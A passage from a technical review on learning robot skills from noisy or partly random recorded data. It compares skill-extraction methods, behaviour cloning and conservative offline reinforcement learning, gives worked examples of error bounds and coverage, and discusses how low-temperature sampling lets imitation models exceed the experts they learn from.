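3. A reward model learns from the new experience. It estimates what each old trajectory would have earned on each training task, and SISL takes the largest of these estimates, Ĝ, as the trajectory's score.
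4. SISL refits the skills on a blend of old and new data. It samples old trajectories in proportion to exp( Ĝ / T ), and then restarts the high-level policy so that it can learn to use the revised skills.

The kitchen experiments use T = 1, so an old trajectory with a predicted return of 4 enters the fit about 55 times as often as one with a predicted return of 0. The share of new data in the blend is

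β = exp( G_on / T ) / ( exp( G_on / T ) + exp( G_off / T ) )

where G_on is the average return of the new trajectories and G_off is the average predicted return of the old ones. If these are 3 and 0.5, new data supply 92% of the fit. The blend thus shifts towards new experience as the agent improves, and it shifts further when the old data are poor.

SiMPL is a fairer comparison for SISL than SPiRL, because SPiRL trains only on the test tasks, while SiMPL also trains on the training tasks. Lee and colleagues gave SISL no more samples or policy updates than SiMPL. At σ = 0.3, SISL completed 3.48 subtasks, averaged over five seeds, compared with 0.81 for SiMPL. Longer training did not help SiMPL. SISL took about 16% more computing time on the training tasks, mostly to refit the skills and train the reward model.

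Lee and colleagues also tested SISL with parts removed. When it reweighted the old data but added no new data of its own, performance fell sharply on the noisier datasets. This version is the closest to SkiP, and the drop would be expected if noise runs through every trajectory and leaves few clean segments to favour. Replacing the weighting with uniform sampling of the old data also hurt performance, so the weighting helped. Discarding the old data made the agent worse too, since some test tasks need behaviour that the training tasks didn't.

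The role of practice is clearest with the purely random dataset, which contains almost nothing worth selecting. SISL's score of 1.68 on it must therefore come mainly from new experience. The same study also suggests that bad skills can be worse than no skills. PEARL, a meta-learning method that uses neither skills nor old data, completed 0.42 subtasks when it received a bonus for exploring, while SiMPL with skills from random data completed 0.02. A high-level policy that can act only through its skills has to explore with them even when they are useless.

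### Adding rewards to the recorded data

If the recorded data include rewards, an algorithm can estimate the quality of each segment before any practice. Anakewat, Osa and Harada tested this idea against SUPE, an unweighted method.

*Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces SUPE, a method designed for data without rewards. SUPE extracts skills from the data with an autoencoder, then uses the same data again during practice. The encoder assigns a code to each old segment, and SUPE adds an optimistic guess at the reward, with a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of state and code. The high-level policy learns from these labelled segments alongside its own experience, and the bonus encourages it to try skills whose results are still uncertain.

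SUPE did well on most of 42 tasks with rare rewards, which is strong evidence that unweighted extraction can work. Most of the data came from competent or mildly noisy behaviour. Wilcoxson and colleagues also compared four datasets of decreasing quality on a large ant maze. SUPE matched or beat the other methods on recordings of a noisy expert, even when the recordings were short pieces that the agent had to join. It also reached its usual final performance with 5% of the trajectories.

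In the worst dataset, the ant moved in a random direction that changed every ten steps, with large errors added to its actions. Every method that relied on skills failed completely on this dataset. The performance of ExPLORe, which reuses old data but chooses actions one at a time, declined more gradually across the four datasets. Random data may still help an agent learn about its surroundings, even when the skills extracted from them are useless.

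SUPE freezes its skills before practice, so the high-level policy can only choose among actions that the decoder can produce. *SPAARS* (2026) calls this limit an "exploitation ceiling". More practice cannot remove the ceiling unless the agent can also change its skills or act without them, which is one reason SISL's periodic refitting helps.

*Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Anakewat, Osa and Harada, 2026) introduces QDOS, which reuses old data in the same way as SUPE but extracts skills differently. QDOS learns a value function from the rewards in the dataset, estimates the advantage A of each 20-step segment, and weights the segment in proportion to exp(A / λ). At λ = 0.5, a segment whose advantage is higher by 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight. QDOS also adds a diversity term with strength α, which rewards skills for producing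 trajectories from which the encoder can recover the code. This term discourages the decoder from ignoring the code, and it is also weighted by advantage.

The table gives scores out of 100, which are success rates except in the kitchen, where they are the share of subtasks completed:

| Task | SUPE | QDOS, α = 0.2 | QDOS, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 83 ± 21 | 86 ± 6 | 96 ± 6 |
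| Ant with a football (antsoccer) | 27 ± 31 | 73 ± 31 | 80 ± 10 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 97 ± 6 | 97 ± 6 | 100 ± 0 |
| Kitchen, "mixed" data | 85 ± 13 | 100 ± 0 | 83 ± 29 |
| Kitchen, "partial" data | 83 ± 15 | 86 ± 25 | 83 ± 30 |
| Drawer, window and cube (scene) | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |

The only large difference was in antsoccer, where the ant has to walk to a ball and push it to a goal. Anakewat and colleagues suggest that the weighting emphasises the moments when the ball moves, which ordinary walking would otherwise crowd out. If so, the rewards helped more by identifying relevant behaviour than by removing noise. The two methods performed almost equally well in the humanoid maze and on the partial kitchen data, where SUPE already did well.

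Even the antsoccer result is uncertain. The averages in the table come from three seeds, although another passage in the same work gives five for all experiments. If the ± figures are standard deviations, Welch's t-test on the difference between 80 and 27 gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The best value of α also varied between tasks. On the mixed kitchen data, α = 0.2 gave a perfect score and α = 0.3 did no better than SUPE, so choosing the better setting for each task after seeing the results makes QDOS look stronger than it would be on a new task.

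The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of weighting, because QDOS adds the diversity term at the same time. In an extra test on high-quality recordings of a robot moving cubes, reducing α brought QDOS closer to SUPE. On those data, the diversity term apparently accounted for much of the difference between the methods, and advantage weights changed little. In antsoccer, Wilcoxson and colleagues improved on standard SUPE without using any rewards during extraction, with a version whose skills move the agent in chosen directions through a learned map of states.

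### Selecting good segments and doing without them

SkiP, SISL and QDOS use the same basic weight, the exponential of a score divided by a temperature. They differ in the feedback behind the score and in what else they change:

| | SkiP | SISL | QDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a segment or trajectory | Log-probability that it is structured | Predicted return on the best-fitting training task | Estimated advantage |
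| Feedback behind the score | About 120 labels | Rewards from new practice | Rewards in the dataset |
| Other changes from the unweighted method | None in the ablation | New data and repeated refitting | A diversity term |

Only the SkiP ablation changes only the weighting, so the direct evidence that feedback during extraction can decide success or failure comes from one simulated kitchen and one kind of noise. Lee and colleagues' results make that failure more credible, because unweighted skills also collapsed in their kitchen under heavy noise. But the same unweighted method lost no performance under mild noise, still worked well with data from a mediocre policy, and was largely unaffected by noise in a simple maze. Together with SUPE's success on many other tasks, this suggests that the failure depends on the conditions. Feedback during extraction seems to matter most when the task requires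 precision, the bad behaviour has no useful parts, and the agent cannot revise its skills later.

These studies did not measure how unweighted skills decline as the share of random trajectories rises from zero to one half. *AWLS* (2026) describes a similar experiment with policies that imitate demonstrations directly, using different mixtures of clean and noisy demonstrations for four tasks in DexArt, a set of tests for simulated robot hands. Success fell for every method as the noisy share grew, but it fell less for a method that uses advantages to steer the policy. In a test with 50 clean and 50 noisy demonstrations of a bucket task, the cloned policy produced both kinds of trajectory, as expected from maximum likelihood.

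Noisy actions matter much less when the algorithm does not copy them. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses demonstrations as a source of practice goals. The agent picks a recorded state that is difficult but within its reach, and learns to reach it through its own attempts. Removing 20% of the observations from each demonstration did little harm. On a disassembly task, demonstrations with random actions led to a much higher success rate than the originals after a million steps of practice. A clumsy trajectory may still pass through useful states, and the agent can find better actions for reaching them. However, it needs an environment to practise in, which an agent restricted to a fixed dataset does not have.

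## Distribution shift, and how rewards help under it

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot find out what happens when it departs from the recorded behaviour, yet both cloning and offline RL lead it to do so. A cloned policy makes small errors that take it into states missing from the dataset. A value-based learner looks for actions better than the recorded ones and may choose an untried action whose estimated value is too high.

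### How a clone drifts away from its data

Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε in any state that the expert visits. Its first mistake can take it to a state outside the data, where it has no example to follow. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple calculation for the worst case. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and an agent that never recovers loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps of an H-step episode. The expected loss is

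Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ · (H − t + 1) ≈ εH²/2

when εH is small. In a kitchen episode of 280 steps with ε = 0.001, the agent loses about 36 steps on average. If each mistake cost only a single step, it would lose 0.28. Doubling the episode to 560 steps raises the loss to about 131, almost four times as much.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the matching guarantee that, over T steps, a clone's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Some tasks show this quadratic growth. The paper's remedy, DAgger, runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. The excess loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. In the kitchen example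 with u = 5, the excess is 1.4 steps, compared with 78 from the quadratic bound. But DAgger needs an environment to run in and an expert to consult, so it does not fit the offline setting.

Quadratic growth is not inevitable, even offline. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse clones that maximise the log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the usual objective. For a deterministic expert, they bound the loss by a constant times

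R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of expert trajectories. The episode length does not appear. The result requires that the candidates include the expert and that the same policy applies at every step. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the clone's normalised loss.

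The "expert" in this theorem can be any policy, good or bad. The theorem guarantees only that the clone will perform about as well as the policy that produced the data, which is of little use if half the data are random.

Robots also face a harder version of the problem because their actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a clone's error in operation can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with task length, even when both expert and clone are simple. For example, a deviation that grows by 5% per step becomes about 130 times as large after 100 steps. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure cannot remove this effect. The paper therefore studies collecting more exploratory data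 and *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between.

Chunking can greatly improve behavioural cloning. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators that imitate people's smooth, varied movements. On two of these tasks, clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while clones that chose 25 at a time worked. The failure was not caused by a shortage of data, since the simulator generated new demonstrations throughout training.

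Park and Levine point to evidence against the obvious explanation, compounding error. On human data, a policy that chooses each action from an observation several steps old can match a chunked one, even though it still samples an action at every step and has as many chances to make a mistake. Another possibility is that a person's next movement depends on more than the current state, such as a plan already under way, and a chunk captures some of that plan. Fixed skills like SPiRL's are also chunks, so they may avoid part of this problem whatever its cause.

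### How a value function overrates untried actions

Offline RL has a different weakness. Suppose the gripper holds the microwave handle, and the learner has to compare three actions:

| Action | Times in the data | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Let go | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Twist | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The network outputs a value for twisting, and the data contain nothing to correct it. A standard algorithm calculates values as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimate. At γ = 0.995, the action that leads to this state therefore gets a value of 0.995 · 0.9, or about 0.90, instead of the correct 0.60. Ten steps before the grasp, the estimate is still 0.86 instead of 0.57.

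Now suppose that, at this earlier point, the data also include another route to the open door, with a correctly estimated value of 0.7. The agent should take that route, but it goes to the handle because the estimated value of doing so is higher, at 0.86. It then twists and earns nothing. An error about an action that nobody tried has made the agent choose wrongly between two actions that the data cover well.

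Such errors can do harm even when they are unbiased, because taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. If all three actions have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is independently and with equal probability 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, at least one estimate is too high seven times out of eight. The highest estimate averages 0.725.

Researchers call this *bootstrapping error* because the algorithm builds value estimates from other value estimates. An agent that can practise eventually tries the twist and corrects its mistake, but only after a lot of extra practice. Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an online method that chooses between a cloned policy and a learning policy by comparing their estimated values. They changed the comparison to evaluate the clone only in states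 from the demonstrations, where the estimates are more reliable. On a simulated drawer-opening task with a sparse reward, the average reward rose from 683 to 2,475. An offline agent can't try the twist, and more data help it only if they include the missing action.

### Keeping untried actions out of the estimates

One remedy is to stay near the data. Kumar and colleagues analyse a simple algorithm of this kind, which ignores every combination of state and action whose share of the data falls below a threshold. In the example it would drop the twist and choose to pull. Continuous actions call for a softer rule. *TD3+BC*, which *Expert or not?* (2025) describes as a simple method that has done well on a variety of tasks, chooses the policy that maximises

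E_D[ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

where a is the recorded action and λ sets how much value counts against closeness.

The squared distance pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, which is a drawback with mixed data. If an expert moves a joint at velocity 1 in half the records, and random velocities average 0 in the other half, the distance term alone would give a velocity of 0.5. The value term has to correct this. If Q rises by 1 for each unit of velocity, λ = 1 raises the policy's velocity to the expert's.

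Another remedy is *pessimism*, which scores rare or untried actions as worse than their estimates. Kumar and colleagues' version counts how often each action occurs in each state and subtracts a penalty from its reward before every backup. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty is

b(s, a) = √(v/n) + √(r/n) + 1/n

where n is the count (at least 1), v is the variance of the next state's estimated value, and r is the average recorded reward. In the example, if outcomes are predictable and the immediate reward is 0, only 1/n remains. Pulling falls from 0.6 to about 0.58, and twisting falls from 0.9 to −0.1.

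A neural network cannot count visits to continuous states, so *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) penalises values directly. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), which compares the learning of mice and machines, describes it as penalising overestimated values of unseen actions. For a finite set of actions, CQL's usual form adds this term to the training loss:

α · ( log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼D}[ Q(s, a) ] )

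The first part lowers the values of all actions, the highest ones most. The second part raises the values of recorded actions in proportion to their frequency. With the estimates in the table, the first part lowers the values of pulling, letting go and twisting with weights of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.45, and the second raises them with weights of 0.60, 0.40 and 0. Together, the two parts lower only the value of twisting. The ordinary part of the loss, which uses the rewards, keeps the other two values from rising far above what the data support.

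*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never evaluates an untried action during value learning. It fits the state's value V(s) to the values of the recorded actions alone, with a lopsided squared error. The error has weight τ when an action's value lies above V(s) and weight 1 − τ when it lies below. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the plain average of the recorded actions, or 0.44 in the example. At τ = 0.9, it is 0.57, close to the value of pulling. IQL then uses V(s) in the backup, so the false 0.9 never spreads. (It still needs a separate rule for turning these values into actions.)

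None of these methods helps in states where every recorded action is poor.

### How coverage limits each method

Kumar and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient, C*. Let d*(s, a) be the share of its time that an optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset made up of the same state and action. C* is the smallest number that satisfies

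d*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C*  for every s and a.

If the optimal policy spends 2% of its time pulling the handle and pulling makes up 0.5% of the data, the ratio is 4, and C* is at least 4. C* equals 1 when the data match the optimal policy's behaviour, and it is infinite if the optimal policy does something that never appears in the data. C* can exceed 1 even when the demonstrator is perfect, for example if the robot starts from different positions after training than in the demonstrations.

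The bounds concern tasks with a finite number of states |S|, where no trajectory can earn a return above 1. N is the number of recorded steps and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

conservative offline RL: √( C*|S|H/N ) + C*|S|H/N

Cloning's second term comes from states missing from the data, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The first term does not shrink. On the optimal policy's path, the behaviour policy takes a wrong action in a share of steps that is at most about C* − 1, which makes about (C* − 1)H wrong actions per episode, and a single one may forfeit the whole return. More data only help the clone to copy these mistakes more accurately. With |S| = H = 100, the bounds are:

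| C* | N | Cloning | Conservative offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1.01 | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 100 million | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 million | 50 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 100 million | 50 | 0.01 |

At C* = 1, every recorded action is right, so there are no mistakes to correct using rewards, and cloning has the better bound. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on |S|H/N with such data by more than a constant factor, and cloning achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. But with slightly imperfect data, at C* = 1.01, offline RL has the better bound once the dataset exceeds about 40,000 steps.

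The last two rows of the table describe an even mixture of expert and random data. If the expert is optimal and contributes half of the steps, then

μ(s, a) = ½ d*(s, a) + ½ d_random(s, a) ≥ ½ d*(s, a)

so the ratio d*/μ is never more than 2. If the expert contributes a share w, then C* is at most 1/w.

The bound for offline RL depends on C* only through N/C*. If the data include rewards, adding a million random steps to a million expert steps therefore does not weaken the guarantee. Cloning's bound of 50 is vacuous, because no policy can lose more than 1. At H = 100, cloning's bound is already vacuous at C* = 1.02, which 2% random data can produce.

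A vacuous bound does not prove that cloning fails. It is looser than a bound for a different algorithm, and both describe worst cases. The noise may fall in states where it does little harm, as it did in Lee and colleagues' simple maze. The theory also assumes that the agent can count visits to each state, which is impossible in a kitchen described by 59 continuous numbers. Still, the theory explains how rewards can make a mixed dataset usable. The good behaviour only has to occur often enough for the algorithm to estimate its value, even if other behaviour is more common.

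### Stitching and critical states

Rewards also let a learner stitch together parts of different trajectories. Suppose one recorded trajectory starts at A, reaches a junction B, then takes a wrong turn and fails. Another starts at D, passes through B and reaches the goal at C. A clone that starts from A reaches B but then turns towards C only half the time. With five such junctions in a row, it succeeds about 3% of the time.

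A value function can solve this problem with the same two recordings. At B, turning towards C has a value near 1 and wandering off has a value of 0. The backup passes the higher value on to A, so the agent learns to go from A to B and then to C, a route that no recording contains. Copying only the successful recording would not work, because it never visits A. Stitching requires the recordings to share a state, or to contain states similar enough for a network to generalise between them.

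Even with near-perfect demonstrations, rewards can help if many actions are good in most states. Kumar and colleagues call a state *critical* if only a few actions are good there. A robot arm far from an object can approach it in many ways and still pick it up, but the grasp itself requires precision. In a maze, the critical states are the narrow doorways. In open space, an agent can use rewards to learn quickly which actions are good enough, while a behaviour-cloned agent keeps learning the demonstrator's exact habits.

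Under simplifying but demanding assumptions, Kumar and colleagues show that offline RL can outperform cloning if the agent meets only about one critical state per episode. The dataset must contain each state as often as the optimal policy visits it and include every action in every state several times. In this analysis, the two methods do equally well at critical states. Offline RL therefore loses its advantage along a cliff edge, where every state is critical because any wrong step ends the attempt.

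They also argue that noisy data can be better than expert data for offline RL, because an agent that has seen what happens near the walls of a tunnel can learn to stay away from them. The experiments support this better than the theory, which offers only weak support. Their bound for such data grows as √H instead of H, but at H = 100 it is still about 10, when the worst possible loss is 1.

### Comparisons of cloning with offline RL

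Kumar and colleagues tested three tasks in which a simulated robot arm works through several stages and ends with a grasp. A scripted expert supplied one set of demonstrations, and a noisy version of the script supplied another that included failed attempts. The dataset sizes were equal and the rewards sparse. These are the success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
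|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

CQL did far better with the noisy data than with the expert data, so the gain did not come from the algorithm alone. The noisy data probably helped because it had wider coverage, including actions that fail and ways to recover from them. The noise was also mild compared with an arm that moves at random. The comparison shows that rewards can make imperfect demonstrations an advantage instead of a handicap, though it does not show how a clone of the noisy data would have done. CQL with noisy data also beat clones of the expert across seven Atari games.

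On expert data, whether CQL did better than cloning depended heavily on tuning. Untuned CQL did better on only one of eleven datasets, which also included ant mazes and a simulated hand, and worse on nine. After tuning, it did better on eight and worse on two. The tuning used only the recorded data. For example, Kumar and colleagues took extremely negative value estimates as a sign of overfitting and responded by randomly switching off part of the value network during training. They also gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best checkpoint from the whole of training.

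This sensitivity may partly explain why cloning beat two offline RL algorithms in Mandlekar and colleagues' test with successful and failed human trajectories, since rewards are useful only if the learner can reliably estimate values from them.

The ant mazes also show how data coverage affects the comparison between CQL and cloning. In the medium maze, tuned CQL reached the goal 56% of the time and cloning 53%, a difference within the margin of error. When the expert data came from more varied starting positions, CQL rose to 67% and cloning only to 55%. In the large maze with the original expert data, cloning succeeded about 5% of the time and CQL never did.

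Full offline RL can also beat simpler uses of rewards. One simpler method estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and improves on it just once. It calculates each action's value as if the agent will return to the recorded behaviour afterwards, so a good action can get a low estimate if bad behaviour usually follows it. On the noisy Atari data, this method did significantly worse than CQL, even though Kumar and colleagues tuned it using test runs in the games.

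Shen and Sloth tested a half-random dataset more directly by replacing half of their drawer-opening demonstrations with data from a random policy. They trained both TD3+BC and a clone on it. TD3+BC learned a good policy, and the clone failed. TD3+BC again learned the better policy when they instead added noise to the expert's actions. The half-random dataset resembles the kitchen dataset on which unweighted skills failed, except that it included rewards. The evidence comes from only one simulated task and two random seeds. It also does not show how informative the rewards had to be, since offline RL sometimes succeeds even with wrong rewards.

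Better generative models have made cloning more competitive. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that clones based on diffusion or consistency models, which can represent several behaviours separately, perform comparably to many popular offline RL methods on the D4RL benchmarks. The scores for the offline RL methods come from a 2022 paper, so the comparison does not cover newer algorithms.

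Offline RL can also improve little on cloning when the demonstrations are good. *SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward function from demonstrations and gives it to offline RL algorithms. These algorithms only matched cloning on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. On ManiSkill2, a set of robot manipulation tasks, cloning did as well as they did at picking up a cube but did worse as the tasks became harder. According to Park and Levine, the largest robot-control systems still rely mainly on cloning, trained on large collections of human demonstrations.

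## Whether good behaviour can be identified without feedback

Offline RL can learn from a half-random dataset because the rewards show which half to use. A learner without rewards needs some other way to tell good behaviour from bad. In the worst case, nothing else in the data distinguishes them, and no algorithm can do better than guessing.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, left and right. The dataset records each action equally often and contains no rewards. In world 1, left pays 1 and right pays 0. In world 2, it is the other way round. The argument needs three premises:

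1. The learner sees only the recorded states and actions.
2. The recordings would look the same in either world, because whoever made them chose left and right equally often in both.
3. The learner must do well in whichever world is real.

Let p be the probability that the learner goes left after training. Premises 1 and 2 make p the same in both worlds. The learner's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible average reward, is 1 − p in world 1 and p in world 2. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2, which a coin toss achieves. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so more recordings don't lower this bound. One correct label, such as "left gave a reward of 1", rules out world 2 and lets the learner reduce its regret to 0.

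With K separate states of this kind, there are 2ᴷ possible worlds, and the learner needs K labels unless a label for one state also applies to others. In robot data, it often does. Wang and colleagues' 120 labels were enough for 1,202 trajectories, presumably because random motion looks much the same wherever the arm is.

Someone could reject premise 3 and settle for a good result on average, but this would still require information about the goal. For example, a designer who gives world 1 a 90% chance expects a regret of only 0.1 from going left, but that calculation uses the 90% as information about the goal.

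Premise 2 is easier to attack, since people whose behaviour is recorded are usually trying to achieve something. Suppose the learner knows that they choose the better action 60% of the time. Each recording of left then multiplies the odds of world 1 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each recording of right divides them by 1.5. After 60 lefts and 40 rights, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. If the learner instead knew that the actors chose the worse action 60% of the time, the same recordings would favour world 2 by the same odds. The learner can tell from the counts which action is more common, but to tell which is better, it must also know whether the actors usually choose well.

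### When most actors are right

Take three experts who each choose the better of two actions 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 · 0.7² · 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any of them, at 35.2%. Larger groups exaggerate the effect in both directions:

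| Number of experts | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 2% |

A clone reproduces the mixture of the experts' behaviour instead of taking this vote, so its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best expert. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for experts who all face the same situations, and then shows a way to exceed it.

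Their solution is to sample from the clone at a low *temperature*. At temperature τ, a model usually picks each action with probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability it learned from the data. If the good action makes up 70% of the data and the bad one 30%, the model picks the good action 70% of the time at τ = 1, 84% at τ = 0.5 and 99.98% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, it always picks the most common action, which amounts to a vote among the experts.

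Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small transformers to predict the next character in transcripts of Lichess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. The transcripts did not include the players' ratings, and the result of a game came after its moves. At τ = 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but they had no such advantage at τ = 1.

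Most of the gain came from a minority of positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

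The 1500 model did not play better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and they found that stronger players' moves varied less in positions common enough to measure. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. This explanation is plausible, though the evidence comes from three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames. A vote among players also cannot produce a move that hardly any of them would find.

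The success also depends on the players' intentions. If they had all been trying to lose, the same procedure would probably have produced a model that lost more reliably than they did.

In theory, low-temperature sampling beats the best expert exactly when the most common action does. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for several experts who are each perfect in one area and random elsewhere, provided that the test covers at least two of the areas. It also holds for a single expert who chooses at random a share ρ of the time and perfectly otherwise. With m possible actions, of which one is best, the probabilities are

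best action: 1 − ρ + ρ/m

any other action: ρ/m

The best action is the most common for any ρ below 1. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the best move has a probability of 13% and each of the others has 3%. A model could therefore learn perfect play from someone who is wrong 87% of the time. The right action only has to be more common than each wrong one. This requires being right more than half the time only if there are two options.

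*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used invented facts to show that a language model can be more accurate than the experts it imitates. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, and the model was trained on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts, it answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and 80 give wrong ones. If the wrong answers are spread over 40 possibilities, about two experts give each one, so the right answer is the most common and the model chooses it at temperature 0.

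But if 30 of those 80 experts share a misconception, it wins by 30 votes to 20, and lowering the temperature only makes the model more certain of it. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often do make the same mistakes. A model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, they show that the model can beat both only if

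E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where r_a(x) is the average reward of expert a on question x, and g(a | x) is the share of the data about x that comes from a. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography, a cryptographer is the reverse, and the test covers both subjects equally. Each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a clone scores 80%, even at temperature 1. If each wrote half the text on both subjects, the clone scores 50%.

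In the experiments, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model if there were enough of them. The model was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to the topics they knew.

Robot data can have the same structure. The behaviour recorded at the microwave handle is mostly competent, so the learner can use location to select good behaviour. At the starting pose, good and poor behaviour are equally common, and the learner needs other information to tell them apart.

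### When only good behaviour repeats itself

An expert who reaches the same state twice will often act in much the same way, while a random policy's actions will vary. At the starting pose, Wang and colleagues' half-random kitchen data therefore resemble the output of Zhang and colleagues' noisy expert with ρ = 0.5. In principle, a learner might be able to remove the noise without labels.

Suppose the random policy draws each of the robot's nine velocities uniformly between −1 and 1. Two such draws differ by less than 0.2 on a given velocity with probability 0.19, and on all nine with probability 0.19⁹, or about one in three million. Two recordings from the same state that match this closely almost certainly show deliberate behaviour. A learner could keep the recordings that match others and discard the rest.

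Several methods try to learn from noisy demonstrations without labels or practice. *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) uses an ensemble of policies and gives each recorded action a weight. A natural weight is the probability an earlier version of the policy gives that action. If two actions make up 60% and 40% of the data, a clone trained with these weights chooses them 69% and 31% of the time. Using that clone to reweight the original data gives 77% and 23%. More rounds have the same effect as lowering the temperature, so they help only if the more common action is the good one.

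*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) uses two baselines: Sasaki and Yamashina's method, and a simpler method that trains several clones and combines their outputs. Combining the outputs can cancel errors that differ between clones, but not errors that all the clones learned from the data.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) starts from the idea that people make mistakes, such as overshooting a target. Its method lets the robot consider actions near the recorded one instead of treating the recording as exactly right. The method links the data to the goal by assuming that people probably meant to do something close to what they did. This assumption is reasonable for a shaky operator but useless for an arm that moves at random.

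The expert share of the data can also matter. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) trains classifiers on labels it generates itself, and it requires experts to have produced more than half of the data. Some condition like this is unavoidable if the two sources differ only in size. At exactly one half, the learner could swap the names "expert" and "non-expert" without changing the data, which is the two-world problem again. Wang and colleagues' kitchen dataset has this even split. A difference in consistency between the two sources might still let the learner tell them apart.

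Wang and colleagues did not test a filter of this sort, so their ablation does not show that labels were the only remedy.

A kitchen state never recurs exactly, so a learner using such a filter would have to decide which states are similar enough to compare. Good behaviour can also vary for good reasons. In Gupta and colleagues' recordings, a person may reach for the kettle on one occasion and the microwave on another, and a strict filter could discard the less common movement along with the noise.

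Finding the intended action may not be enough either. In Lee and colleagues' kitchen data with noise of σ = 0.3, averaging nine recordings of the same moment would reduce the error to 0.1. But averaging cannot recover the later steps of a task if the noise kept the robot from ever reaching them.

Agreement between recordings cannot identify good behaviour when the errors are systematic. A script that always closes the gripper a centimetre short of the handle is more consistent than any person, and an arm that never moves is more consistent still. Agreement can sort the recordings into groups, but the learner needs other information to choose between the groups. Knowing that the bad behaviour is random is enough. Otherwise, one or two labels per group might do, far fewer than 120.

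### When recordings stop at failure

The way people collect data can also favour good behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used offline RL to train policies on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true rewards. These policies were often good, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards.

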